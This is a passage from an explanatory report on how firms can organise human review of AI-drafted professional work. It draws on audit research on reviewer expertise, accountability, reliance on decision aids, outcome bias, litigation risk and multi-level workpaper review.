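Seethamraju and Hecimovic did not observe a loss of competence, but they caution that their interviewees' views may be optimistic. Many of the interviewees help decide how their firms use AI, and nobody tested their staff. The reviewers they described had also learned to do the work by hand before AI took it over, so their competence wouldn't show whether AI prevents newcomers from learning it.

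### Who should check which AI work?

These studies suggest dividing a review by the knowledge each check requires. The assignments in the table are inferences, since the experiments tested older systems and most didn't involve reviewing a draft.

| What needs checking | Suitable reviewer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether cited sources exist and contain the stated figures | A junior with access to the sources | Looking something up takes little expertise, and even an expert can't recognise every plausible invention |
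| Whether standard items are present | A junior with a good list | The junior only has to recognise the items |
| Whether something unusual is missing | Someone who knows the subject and the client | The reviewer has to know what could matter in this case |
| Whether the conclusion makes sense | Someone who could have reached it unaided | A novice can't judge whether the answer is reasonable |
| Whether to delete a passage that software has flagged | Someone who knows the subject | Novices may treat a warning as proof of an error |

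A reviewer needs expertise in the subject of the draft, and seniority is a poor substitute for it. An audit partner with 20 years' experience may be a novice when reviewing a memo about cryptocurrency, and may be less willing than a junior to admit not knowing the subject.

Many firms will be tempted to have juniors use AI to produce work they couldn't have done themselves. A junior who drafts a simple memo by hand usually makes mistakes that a supervisor can recognise as a beginner's. With a language model, the same junior can submit a fluent memo on a difficult question without being able to tell whether it is right. The supervisor then has to do the whole substantive review, and can no longer judge from the quality of the writing how much the junior understood.

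### Where will the next reviewers come from?

Experienced reviewers know what a lease summary should contain partly because they once wrote summaries that left things out and had a supervisor send them back. If AI writes the first drafts, juniors get less of that practice. The firm may not notice for years, because the people reviewing the drafts learned before AI wrote them.

Suppose a firm has 30 reviewers, each of whom finds 60% of the important omissions in a draft. The firm gives all drafting to AI, and juniors who never learned to draft will find only 40% when they become reviewers. The first of these juniors become reviewers after five years, and from then on three of them replace older colleagues each year. The average stays at 60% for the first five years, falls to 50% by year ten and reaches 40% by year fifteen. These figures are invented, but any firm that promotes from within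 would have a similar delay. A firm that tested its reviewers in year four would find no decline, and by the time the decline was obvious, several years of juniors would have missed the practice in drafting.

This outcome is not inevitable. Juniors might learn from correcting AI drafts, especially since they could see many more cases than they could have written up themselves, but none of the studies above tested this. They would probably learn more if somebody told them what they had missed, since a person who overlooks an omission learns nothing from it. AI may also improve enough that firms need fewer skilled reviewers, but a firm can't assume this while it still depends on people to find the errors.

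Firms could also replace some of the lost practice with training. Sutton and colleagues' 2018 article describes a program in which insolvency professionals with one to three years' experience made the decisions in re-enactments of 12 real cases. Early results showed that they understood the key information better afterwards, though that falls short of expertise. In systems designed to teach people as they work, explanations alone helped modestly or not at all, but a newer design that matched explanations to the user's level and grouped information on the screen as experts do gave users more expert-like knowledge.

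The simplest safeguard would be to have juniors write some drafts without AI and have experienced people correct them. McCall and colleagues' results suggest judging this practice by how well juniors can later work alone, because their unaided drafts will often be worse than the AI's. The practice would immediately slow work and take up supervisors' time, but the firm wouldn't benefit until those juniors became reviewers, and by then some would be working for a competitor.

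## Does having to justify a judgment make people check better?

Training skilled reviewers takes years, but a firm can change what it asks of its current reviewers right away. Firms usually make them sign for the work or explain their conclusions. Both requirements create accountability, the expectation of having to answer to someone for a judgment. People who expect to explain themselves generally put more thought into a decision, though that doesn't guarantee a better one.

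### Pressure with and without an aid

In *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, Ashton (1990) asked auditors to predict companies' bond ratings, which grade how likely a company is to repay its debts. The auditors had three financial measures for each company and chose among four rating categories. Some also had a decision aid, a score from a simple formula that combined the three measures. Ashton put some auditors under pressure with a cash prize for the two best performers out of 51, with feedback, or with a requirement to justify their predictions in writing.

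Without the aid, all three kinds of pressure helped. Auditors under no pressure got 4.64 ratings right on average, compared with 5.31 for those who had to justify their predictions, 5.55 for those with feedback and 5.58 for those competing for the prize. The aid alone helped more than any of the three pressures, but adding the prize to the aid made the predictions slightly worse.

| Ashton's groups | Mean correct ratings | Variance |
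|---|---|---|
| No aid, no prize | 4.64 | 3.57 |
| No aid, prize | 5.58 | 1.74 |
| Aid, no prize | 6.38 | 1.85 |
| Aid, prize | 6.04 | 3.35 |

The aid added 1.74 correct ratings for auditors with no prize at stake, but only 0.46 for those competing for one. The prize also narrowed the spread of scores among auditors without the aid and widened it among those with it. Hayes (2006) reports in *An examination of the factors that influence an auditor's decision* that having to justify their predictions also made Ashton's auditors rely less on the aid.

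The prize probably discouraged auditors from following the aid, because everyone who simply followed it would get the same score and couldn't count on finishing in the top two. To win, an auditor had to depart from the aid and hope to get lucky. An auditor who has to justify a rating doesn't need to outdo a colleague. But "the formula gave this rating" is a thin explanation, and an auditor who has to write a fuller one may start looking for reasons the formula left out.

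In a second bond-rating experiment, published in 1992, Ashton found that a justification requirement and a decision aid each made auditors more accurate and more consistent. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the two fit together fairly well once we see what consistency contributes. Researchers who study judgment often use this formula, given here without a term for anything the person knows that a formula can't capture:

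accuracy = knowledge × consistency × predictability

Accuracy is the correlation between a person's judgments and the true outcomes. Knowledge is how well the person's weights on the evidence match the best weights, and consistency is how closely the person sticks to those weights from one case to the next. Predictability is how well the best possible formula would predict those outcomes. If predictability is 0.8, an auditor's knowledge is 0.9 and the auditor's consistency is 0.7, accuracy is about 0.50. Raising consistency to 0.9 raises accuracy to about 0.65 with no change in the auditor's knowledge of bonds.

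An auditor who has to explain each rating will probably settle on a rule and apply it consistently, as a formula does. Requiring justification and providing a decision aid are therefore partly substitutes. When an auditor already follows an aid, having to justify ratings can add little consistency, and may reduce it by encouraging the auditor to depart from the aid. The average gain from justification in the 1992 experiment could have come mainly from the auditors who had no aid.

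Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001), in *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid*, found a similar pattern. Having to justify every answer improved people's performance when they had no aid. When they had one, it did not improve their performance or increase their agreement with the aid. The experiments agree that justification helps people who work without an aid, but they disagree on whether it makes people who have one rely on it less.

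Some of the resistance to decision aids may come from overconfidence, which a demand for reasons does little to correct. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, note that only 2 of 91 auditors used the aid consistently in Ashton's bond-rating task. In their own experiments, people judged whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could consult an equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. They seldom consulted it, were less accurate than the equation alone would have been, and greatly overestimated their own accuracy. Learning the right answer after each case didn't reduce their overconfidence, but enhanced feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy did, and it also led them to use the equation more.

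Consistency helps a person who rates many similar bonds, but the gains don't carry over well to reviewing AI drafts. A reviewer can be consistent by never opening any citation, and will then miss every invented one.

### More caution and more effort

DeZoort, Harrison and Taylor (2006) compared four degrees of accountability among 160 auditors making materiality judgments. Some auditors were anonymous. Others expected a superior to review their judgments, expected to have to justify them, or expected feedback on them. Auditors who expected justification or feedback made more cautious judgments, and differed less from one another, than auditors who were anonymous or expected only a review. Stronger accountability also led auditors to spend longer on the task and write longer explanations.

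A firm might welcome all of these effects, but none of them means the judgments are more accurate. Suppose the best materiality threshold for a client is $500,000. Ten auditors who all choose $300,000 are more cautious, and agree more, than ten whose choices are spread evenly from $350,000 to $650,000. But the first ten are each off by $200,000, while the second ten are off by less than $100,000 on average.

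Caution can also reduce fabrications in an AI draft while adding omissions. A reviewer who deletes every statement that is hard to confirm can defend each deletion, but will remove true statements that the reader needs along with some fabricated ones.

Research on pay shows a similar gap between effort and results. Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) report that financial incentives significantly improved performance in no more than half of the laboratory studies in an earlier review, and argue that a lack of skill can stop extra effort from improving performance. In a 1996 review of incentive experiments, Bonner, Young and Hastie found frequent gains in tasks that need attention more than skill, such as spotting typing errors, weaker evidence of gains in judgments, and essentially no gains in problem-solving. By analogy, pressure should help a reviewer match the figures in a memo to a ledger more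 than it helps one decide whether the memo's argument holds.

Trying harder can also help people think of missing items, if they already know them. Libby and Lipe (1992) had people memorise a list of accounting controls and paid some of them for each one they remembered. The paid group worked about 16% longer and recalled 12.0 controls on average, against 9.8 for the unpaid group. When people only had to recognise the controls, pay made almost no difference (16.3 against 15.8). A reviewer who expects to answer for omissions may therefore search memory harder and find more of them. But even the paid group recalled fewer controls than the unpaid group recognised, so a good list helped more than the added motivation did.

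### Errors that effort can't cure

Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, proposes that whether accountability reduces a bias depends on the bias's cause. Some biases arise because people could do better but don't think the benefit is worth the effort, and accountability raises that benefit. Other biases come from the information people remember or are given, and from how they use it. Accountability doesn't change what people know or remember, so it should not reduce these biases.

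Kennedy tested how accountability, meaning having to justify a judgment, affects two biases, and classed only the first, recency, as a matter of effort. Recency is the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence one saw last. The second, the curse of knowledge, is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what a less informed person would think. Accountability eliminated recency among MBA students but did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either the students or professional auditors.

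The auditors showed no recency. Kennedy suggests that they brought the habits of an accountable workplace into the experiment. If so, a further demand for accountability had no recency left to correct. This can't be true of all auditors, because *Eliminating recency with self‐review* (Ashton and Kennedy, 2002) found recency when staff auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. A simple review of their own work removed it.

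The curse of knowledge could be a serious problem for people who check summaries. A reviewer who has just read a lease knows that the landlord can end it early. If the summary leaves this out, the reviewer may unknowingly fill the gap from memory and judge the summary clear and complete, but a client who reads only the summary can't fill that gap. If Kennedy's distinction holds here, telling reviewers that they will answer for omissions won't stop them from filling gaps. They would need to compare the documents point by point. Reading the source first still protects reviewers from accepting the draft's answer too readily, but it may also make omissions harder for them to notice.

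Accountability may not correct even a bias that comes from careless thinking if the person doesn't know how to think carefully about the task. In *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments*, auditors rated fraud as less likely when the client's management was likeable, though likeability isn't evidence of honesty. Some auditors were told before reading the case that they would have to explain their judgment, while others were told only when they were about to record it. The earlier notice reduced the effect of likeability, but only among auditors who had previously helped assess the risk of fraudulent reporting. Among those without this experience, liking management affected how they interpreted evidence about its character and attitudes, even with the earlier notice.

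Experience wasn't randomly assigned, so the experienced auditors may have differed in other ways. Still, Kennedy's argument predicts this result, because extra thought helps people discard irrelevant facts only if they can tell which facts are irrelevant. A junior who has to justify accepting an AI memo on an unfamiliar subject may work hard and still write a sincere defense of a wrong answer.

### Explaining the answer or the route to it

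Kim and Trotman (2015), in *The comparative effect of process and outcome accountability in enhancing professional scepticism*, compared auditors who expected to justify how they reached their judgments (process accountability) with auditors who expected to justify the final judgments themselves (outcome accountability). The first group showed more professional scepticism across four measures. Novices gained more from process accountability than audit seniors did.

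A likely reason is that someone who only has to defend an answer can choose it first and find arguments for it afterwards. Koonce's auditors came to believe more in an explanation after writing down why it might be correct, which shows how such an exercise can backfire. By contrast, someone who has to describe the steps they took must first carry some out. Outcomes are also a poor basis for judging reviewers of AI drafts, because most errors they miss never come to light, and when one does, hindsight makes it look easier to catch than it was.

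The two experiments measured different things, which can explain why novices benefited most here but only experienced auditors benefited in the likeability experiment. A novice can quickly learn to doubt more and ask for more evidence, and has more room to improve than a senior who already does so. Telling a relevant warning sign from an irrelevant one takes knowledge that instructions given on the day can't supply. Kim and Trotman's result is therefore a reason to expect accountable juniors to ask more questions, but a weaker reason to expect them to find more errors.

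### When the superior's view is known

Accountability to a superior gives people a reason to think carefully, but also a reason to agree with the superior. If they know what the superior thinks, they can agree without thinking carefully.

Duh, Chang and Chen (2007), in *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments*, tested this on 136 auditors, using two tasks about a fictitious chip maker. In one, the company's profit margin had risen sharply, and its manager attributed this to a different mix of products and better production technology. In the other, prices on 2 of 32 purchase orders didn't match the invoices, and management explained that the supplier had raised its prices after the orders went out. Auditors in the accountable groups read that their own manager would evaluate their judgments, that the evaluation would affect their promotion and pay, and that they would have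 to explain themselves at a meeting within a week.

Each auditor gave a first judgment, then learned the manager's attitude to the client's explanations and judged again. Some managers were inclined to believe the client, some stressed objectivity and some stressed scepticism. Auditors shifted their judgments of the profit margin toward the manager's view, most of all when the manager was inclined to believe the client. The manager's view had no significant effect on their judgments of the purchase orders. Duh and colleagues argue that testing purchase orders is a more structured task, with clearer guidelines and fewer acceptable answers, so auditors have less room to justify what the manager wants.

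Taking two judgments from each person let the researchers measure the shift directly, but it also drew attention to the one thing that had changed between the judgments. The hint about the manager's preference was also strong. In a first pretest with milder wording from an earlier experiment by Peecher, auditors didn't perceive the managers' preferences as significantly different. And because each task had only one case, something other than structure could explain the contrast between tasks.

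Duh and colleagues describe other experiments that make the basic finding more credible. In Peecher's 1996 experiment, auditors whose firm encouraged them to make use of the client's insights found the client's explanation more plausible, provided the client had high integrity. In 2001, Turner studied what auditors did before judging whether customers would pay what they owed. When the reviewer tended to believe the client, auditors examined fewer pieces of evidence and followed the leads in the client's explanation more closely than when the reviewer was sceptical. Auditors who didn't know the reviewer's preference generally behaved as if the reviewer were sceptical.

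Turner's result is the more worrying one for AI review, because a superior can't tell from a finished file which searches the reviewer didn't do. A reviewer may check a draft better if the partner says nothing about it than if the partner says that the new system is excellent and checking should take ten minutes, because those remarks reveal the conclusion the partner expects. The effect should be smaller for checks with a definite answer, such as whether a cited case exists, than for judgments about whether a draft's explanation is good enough.

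Conformity can also help a firm. In a 1996 experiment by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed, auditors considered a client facing a lawsuit. They chose a clean audit opinion when they had to answer to the client, who they knew wanted one, and a qualified opinion when they had to answer to a partner who they knew preferred that. Reviewers might therefore be more demanding if they know their superior distrusts unsupported statements. However, they would still be following the superior's view, even when it was wrong.

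### Accountability for following a machine

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, using a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. People who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had reported the same benefit in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance.

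Skitka's flight simulation is closer to AI review than most of the audit evidence, because it measured errors instead of caution or agreement. The correct readings were on the instruments, so a person who looked would find the error. Checking can also expose many fabricated citations, but a reviewer can't find an omitted fact by checking a file that doesn't contain it.

The benefit was less clear among professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues placed airline-style accountability demands on pilots flying a simulator with advanced automation, and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. If so, making careless pilots feel accountable might change little.

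The pilots may resemble Kennedy's auditors, who already had the habits that accountability was supposed to create. If so, requiring another signature will improve checking least among conscientious professionals. It might still help where people see checking AI work as a formality and don't expect to have to justify their judgments.

Accountability could also make people rely on AI more. In the house-price experiment by Aghazadeh and colleagues, participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight when reporting a value on a loan application than when deciding whether to sell. The researchers see the degree of accountability as a key difference between these two kinds of decision. Someone who has to defend a figure to an outsider may find an algorithm attractive because it looks impartial. The two decisions also differ in other ways, so accountability may not be the whole explanation. Ashton's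 auditors, by contrast, relied less on a formula when they had to justify themselves.

An experiment by Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, should help separate these possibilities. They registered their plan in April 2026, before collecting data. They intend to distinguish the effects of who takes the blame for an error, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Most workplaces change several of these at once when they introduce a sign-off rule. The planned measures include both forecast accuracy and the weight people give to advice.

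### What should a sign-off rule require?

The easiest rule to write makes reviewers justify their judgment only when they disagree with the AI. Grant Thornton's memo requirement for sample sizes worked this way. Jones and colleagues found that having to justify disagreement made people agree more with an aid in every condition they tested. They also found partial support for the idea that it improved performance more than having to justify every answer did. They recommend it to anyone who wants an aid to have more influence, which makes sense only when the aid is good enough to warrant it.

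Suppose a reviewer receives 100 conclusions from an AI system, and ten of them are wrong. The reviewer corrects eight of the ten but also changes ten of the 90 that were right, so 12 errors remain. The firm then starts requiring a memo for each change, and the reviewer makes half as many changes of both kinds. The reviewer now corrects four wrong conclusions and spoils five right ones, leaving 11 errors. The total falls by one, but six of the AI's own errors remain instead of two.

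These figures are invented. A rule that discourages good and bad changes equally reduces errors only if most of the changes were bad. That may be true when auditors second-guess an accurate formula, but it is unlikely when reviewers strike out citations because they can't find the source, since such objections are usually right. A firm that wants explanations should therefore ask for them whether the reviewer accepts or rejects an important statement, and should tell reviewers about this requirement before they open the draft.

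The explanation should also be hard to produce without doing the check. A reviewer can tick a box marked "citations verified" without checking anything. Having to record the page and copy out the supporting sentence for each important claim forces the reviewer to open the source, and nobody can copy a sentence from a court case that doesn't exist. This wouldn't catch every fabrication, since a real sentence may fail to support the claim beside it.

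Checks for omissions are harder to document. A reviewer can note which parts of the source documents they read and what they expected to find before seeing the draft, and a supervisor can compare these notes with what the draft covers. This shows whether the reviewer looked for omissions, but it can't show that nothing is missing, so reviewers who are asked to certify completeness may sign a statement without knowing that it's true.

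Reviewers also need time and the authority to stop a draft. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that human oversight can become a procedural checkpoint, with people formally responsible for decisions they can't practically examine. Suppose checking a memo properly takes 90 minutes and the firm allows 20. A stricter sign-off rule won't give reviewers the other 70 minutes. They will probably spend less time checking and describe their checks more fully, and if the firm measures compliance by counting completed forms, the rule will appear to work.

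A reviewer can now ask a language model to write the justification, including a plausible account of the steps taken, so a supervisor can no longer treat thoughtful reasons as evidence that the reviewer thought of them. To check, the supervisor could pick two or three statements from the justification and ask the reviewer to open the sources and show where each one came from.

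## How are reviewers judged when they check, override or miss an error?

Asking reviewers to open the sources works only if they aren't penalized for doing so. Most checks find nothing wrong, and on a timesheet those checks are hard to distinguish from wasted time.

Auditors' checks often find nothing wrong. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in an early version of *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (2021), cite an analysis of 160 samples that auditors tested on 51 audits. Nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement, and in 90% the misstatement was no more than 0.5% of the recorded balance. In their own experiment, 26% of the participants said they had never detected a material misstatement. Auditing standards still require auditors to follow up warning signs, so an auditor can repeatedly do the right thing and find no misstatement, while going over budget and irritating the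 client. The researchers call this "costly skepticism".

### The same work, rated by its result

In an experiment reported in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016), supervisors evaluated a staff auditor who had investigated a possible problem. The auditor's judgments and actions were the same in every version of the case, but the investigation uncovered a misstatement in only some of them. Supervisors gave the auditor lower ratings when the investigation didn't find one. Auditors in the field said they expected their own superiors to do the same.

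Consulting a superior during the investigation raised the auditor's ratings but didn't remove the outcome effect. Schaefer and Brazel add in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that the effect persisted even when the evaluators had approved the extra work themselves.

Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in a research note also titled *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, replicated the result and tested a remedy in which the auditor recorded in the budget file that the overrun came from following up a warning sign. Supervisors still penalised the auditor.

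Supervisors can learn something about a reviewer's instincts from a check that finds an error, but almost nothing from one that doesn't, so they have little basis for marking someone down for a single fruitless check. Suppose half of a firm's reviewers choose well what to check and find an error in 6% of their checks, while the other half find one in 3%. After a single check that finds an error, the probability that the reviewer belongs to the better half rises from 50% to 67%. After one that finds nothing, it falls only to 49%.

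### Why one good rating may not help

The obvious solution is to reward people for sensible checks, whatever they find. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this by having 112 audit seniors read a scenario in which they had done extra work on a client's depreciation, found nothing, annoyed the client and gone over budget. Their manager then rated them as having either exceeded or met expectations.

Next, the seniors tested the client's sales, which had grown by 9% while measures such as the number of customers had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%. Among seniors without the good rating, 35% wanted more work done when the fall was smallest and 70% when it was largest. The size of the fall made little difference to how often seniors with the good rating wanted more work, and only 44% did when it was largest. They had noticed the discrepancy but were less inclined to act on it. When the fall was largest,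 53% of them planned to raise the discrepancy with their manager, compared with 79% of the others.

The researchers' explanation is that auditors saw the good rating as luck that was unlikely to recur, and preferred to stop while their rating was good. The evidence is suggestive at best. Each group had only about 18 people, so the gap between 70% and 44% could be due to chance. Across all three versions, the good rating made no clear difference to how many seniors wanted more work.

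Audit seniors who believed that their managers at work would reward a justified investigation even if it found nothing were more motivated to be sceptical. In the published article, Brazel and colleagues report that a supervisor who consistently rewarded such investigations made auditors less averse to risk and more sceptical.

### Fear of a lawsuit

Auditors also have to think about how a court would judge them. *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008) reports an experiment in which 118 audit practitioners relied more on an aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high, or when the client's controls were likely to miss errors. According to *Auditors & Decision Aids*, an earlier summary, the aid's recommendation was deliberately unrealistic, yet auditors appeared to defer to it when both risks were high. Those who relied on it heavily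 had little confidence in their final decisions but believed that using the aid would help them in court.

This would be strong evidence that fear of legal consequences causes over-reliance, but Bentley University found Hunton guilty of misconduct, according to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. The university's ethics officer wrote that all of Hunton's research while on its faculty "must now be considered suspect", so the result needs support from other work.

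*The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* reports a larger experiment, with 235 seniors and managers from two Big Four firms. The auditors estimated how much a client's customers would fail to pay and recommended an adjustment to the accounts. They then saw advice from a decision aid that had been right 8 times out of 10, and could revise their answers. Some had plenty of time, while others had a limit far below the average time taken in a pilot test. The task was either simple, with the data in tables, or complex, with the same data in prose. The researchers also varied the likelihood and consequences of a lawsuit.

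The table shows the average weight of advice, where 1 means full adoption.

| Working conditions | Low litigation risk | High litigation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ample time, simple task | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Ample time, complex task | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Short time, simple task | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Short time, complex task | 0.69 | 0.92 |

Time pressure had the largest effect. Someone reviewing a long AI memo against a deadline, for a client who might sue, works under conditions like those in the bottom right cell. But the experiment measured reliance, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the auditors in that cell made worse decisions. The published figures also imply that the three factors explain about 86% of the variation in reliance. That is unusually high for an experiment on human judgment, so other researchers should reproduce the effects before anyone depends on their size.

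A later experiment did not find that litigation risk increased reliance on decision aids. In *The Effect of Litigation Risk and Task Complexity on the Auditors' Reliance*, Abdallah, Gomaa and Ramadan (2022) told some of 80 auditors in Egypt that a material misstatement would bring a 95% chance of a lawsuit, and told others that the chance was 5%. The auditors facing the higher risk were no more inclined to rely on aids, and preferred their own judgment. However, the auditors rated their own reliance on a five-point scale, which is a weaker measure than how far people change an answer after seeing advice. Auditors' expectations about courts may also differ between countries. Fear of lawsuits probably increases reliance in some settings, but the evidence is too limited to say how much.

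### How jurors judge auditors who use an aid

Auditors have some reason to expect a decision aid to protect them in court. *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes* (Jennings, Kneer and Reckers, 1993) describes firms adopting aids partly to have a standard they could defend in court. If an auditor then departs from that standard, the other side can use the departure as an argument against the auditor.

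In 2002, Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton tested how jurors judge auditors who use a decision aid, varying how reliable the aid was and whether the auditor had followed it. Jurors were more lenient toward auditors who had followed a highly reliable aid and harsher toward those who had overridden one. Rufus's *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability* extended the idea to tax work with 226 jurors and found that following the aid's recommendation reduced the preparer's liability, whether or not the aid was reliable.

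These experiments concern cases that had already gone wrong. When an auditor rightly overrides an aid and prevents an error, there is no lawsuit for jurors to hear. Courts therefore see only the bad overrides, and a reviewer who learns from court cases will think overriding is more dangerous than it is.

Investigating a risk can also count against an auditor. *Do Jurors Hold Auditors to a Different Negligence Standard* cites a 2010 experiment by Reffett in which auditors faced greater liability the more deeply they had investigated a fraud risk. A juror can easily ask why an auditor who suspected fraud didn't find it, while one who never suspected it seems merely unlucky.

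Results are mixed when AI does the audit work. Libby and Witz (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, ran two experiments that varied whether a human or AI performed the procedures and whether the firm had taken care to appear independent of its client. An apparent conflict of interest hurt jurors' view of the firm significantly less when the firm used AI. Jurors may have reasoned that software, unlike a human auditor, isn't influenced by the prospect of a job with the client.

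Data analysis often flags more unusual transactions than an audit team can follow up, so it follows up only a sample. In an experiment by Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020), jurors judged auditors more negligent when AI chose the sample than when members of the audit team did.

These results are compatible, because using AI may be a good defence against a charge of favouritism but a poor one against a charge of carelessness. In other experiments, auditors' reliance on technology led jury-eligible participants to assign them more liability only when the task required subjective judgment and the missed misstatement was fraudulent.

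Jurors seem fairly tolerant of doctors who follow AI. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes a study in which participants favoured physicians who accepted AI recommendations, even when the recommendations turned out to be wrong. But those systems advised on treatment, which is different from drafting a document that a professional then signs.

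### When accepting the AI's answer is the safe choice

These pressures can make it rational for a reviewer to skip a check that would benefit the client. Suppose a statement in an AI memo has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the client will lose $50,000 if it is. Checking the statement costs $500 and would certainly reveal the error. The check saves the client $2,500 on average, so it is worth doing.

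The reviewer's own calculation is different. If reviewers care only about how others judge them, checking pays when

p × (C + d × B) > (1 − p) × K

where p is the chance that the statement is wrong, C is the credit for finding an error, B is the blame for missing one, d is the chance that a missed error ever comes to light, and K is the penalty for a check that finds nothing. Suppose the credit is 3 points on a performance rating, the blame is 10, the chance of discovery is 10% and the penalty is 1. The left side is 0.05 × (3 + 1), or 0.20, and the right side is 0.95. The reviewer does better by accepting the statement.

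Following an approved aid makes this worse by reducing B, because the reviewer can say that anyone would have trusted the firm's own tool. A tight budget increases K. Overriding the AI adds a risk, because a reviewer who turns out to be wrong has also departed from the firm's standard.

All these numbers are invented, and many reviewers check because they care about the client or take pride in their work. The formula is still useful for comparing remedies. Doubling the credit for finding an error raises the left side only to 0.35, and the credit would have to exceed 18 points before checking became worthwhile for the reviewer. Reducing the penalty to 0.2 would make it worthwhile without any extra credit. This fits another finding by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, that reliable rewards can increase scepticism when they are given for justified checks that find nothing, but not when they are given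 for finding misstatements.

### Does liability for AI errors push the other way?

One can object that a language model's reliability isn't known. A professional who submits a court case invented by a language model can't easily argue that the firm's tool had a good record on such questions, and anyone can show in a minute that the case doesn't exist. Professional firms have already had public failures because they didn't verify AI content.

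In the formula, this raises both the blame for a missed error and the chance of discovery. If the blame is 40 points and the chance of discovery is 60%, the left side becomes 0.05 × (3 + 24), or 1.35, and the reviewer is better off checking even with the full penalty for finding nothing.

This objection is persuasive for invented citations but much weaker for omissions. A missing lease clause may never be noticed, and if it is, the reviewer can argue that leaving it out was a reasonable judgment. Fear of liability should therefore make reviewers check citations more carefully, but not necessarily look harder for missing material.

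Liability is also a remote threat. Most lawsuits against auditors settle, so juries seldom decide them, whereas a supervisor judges the reviewer's hours on every job. When the threat of liability conflicts with pressure from the supervisor, the supervisor will probably influence the reviewer more.

### Recording and rewarding checks that find nothing

An employer should start by removing the penalty. The failed 2019 remedy suggests that explaining an overrun isn't enough, so it is better to prevent the overrun by budgeting time for checks. If a memo contains 40 statements that need checking and each takes ten minutes, the budget should include 400 minutes for checking. A reviewer who spends all 400 minutes and finds no errors is then still on budget.

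Supervisors should also rate a reviewer's decision to check an output before they learn what the check found. The reviewer would note what seemed doubtful and why, and the supervisor would record whether that justified the time. Approval alone didn't protect auditors in the experiments, so supervisors must not change the rating once they know the result. This proposal is based on those findings and needs testing.

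The record of each check can be short, with just the statement, the reason for checking it, the source and page, the result and the time spent. A form that takes longer to fill in than the check itself will discourage checking. Schaefer and Brazel describe a survey in which auditors said that inspections and workpaper reviews made them more sceptical, while time pressure and excessive documentation made them less so.

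With these records, the firm can also learn from checks that find no errors. If reviewers check n randomly chosen statements and find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n, which is about 1% after 300 checks. The calculation assumes that the checks would have caught any error, and it covers false statements but not omissions. A firm that records only the errors people find can't calculate an error rate, because it doesn't know how many statements they checked.

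Rewards should be a routine part of evaluation, since auditors may treat an occasional award as luck. They shouldn't depend on the number of checks, or reviewers will spend their time on easy ones, such as dates and company names. Supervisors also need support from their own superiors. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer surveyed 127 auditors, most of whom had evaluated subordinates, and found that evaluators rated costly scepticism higher when they expected their superiors to approve. A manager who has to explain every extra hour to a partner will press reviewers to avoid extra hours.

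Detailed records carry a legal risk because they can show that a reviewer doubted a statement and still missed the error, so some firms may prefer to write less down. But US auditors must document the basis for their conclusions, and a firm with no record of its checks will struggle to show that anyone did them.

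## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

Audit firms have several people review a file before issuing a report, in the hope that each will catch errors the others missed. If this works, a firm could deal with errors in AI drafts by adding reviewers.

### How a file moves up the firm

*The Impact of Audit Review and Related Accountability on Auditor Performance* (Hegazy and Kamareldawla, 2024) describes an audit team as typically including staff, seniors, managers and a partner. A staff auditor usually performs a test, records it in a workpaper and signs it. A senior or manager then reviews the workpaper in detail and signs to confirm that the preparer did enough work and followed the approved plan. Later reviews are more general. Ballou notes that senior managers and partners rarely review workpapers in detail and concentrate on issues that others have already raised. If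 the preparer and the first reviewer both miss an error, the partner may never look at the page that contains it.

Researchers divide errors in workpapers into mechanical and conceptual ones. A mechanical error is a wrong calculation or a figure copied incorrectly from elsewhere in the file. A conceptual error is a misapplied test or a misread result, such as concluding that no more testing is necessary after finding several mistakes in a sample. Professional guidance has advised seniors to look for mechanical errors and managers to look for conceptual ones.

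### Which rank finds which errors

Ramsay (1994) found that managers caught more of the conceptual errors in a set of workpapers, while seniors caught more of the mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one level down, with seniors better at conceptual errors and staff auditors better at mechanical ones. When they combined individual auditors' results into pairs, a senior paired with a staff auditor did better than two auditors of the same rank.

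Recent practice may partly explain why junior people find more mechanical errors. Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, had 76 master's students review a workpaper with eight planted errors. Some had just prepared similar work for another client, while others had only reviewed such work. Those who had prepared it found more mechanical errors. If a firm gives all preparation to AI, its juniors could lose some of their advantage as reviewers.

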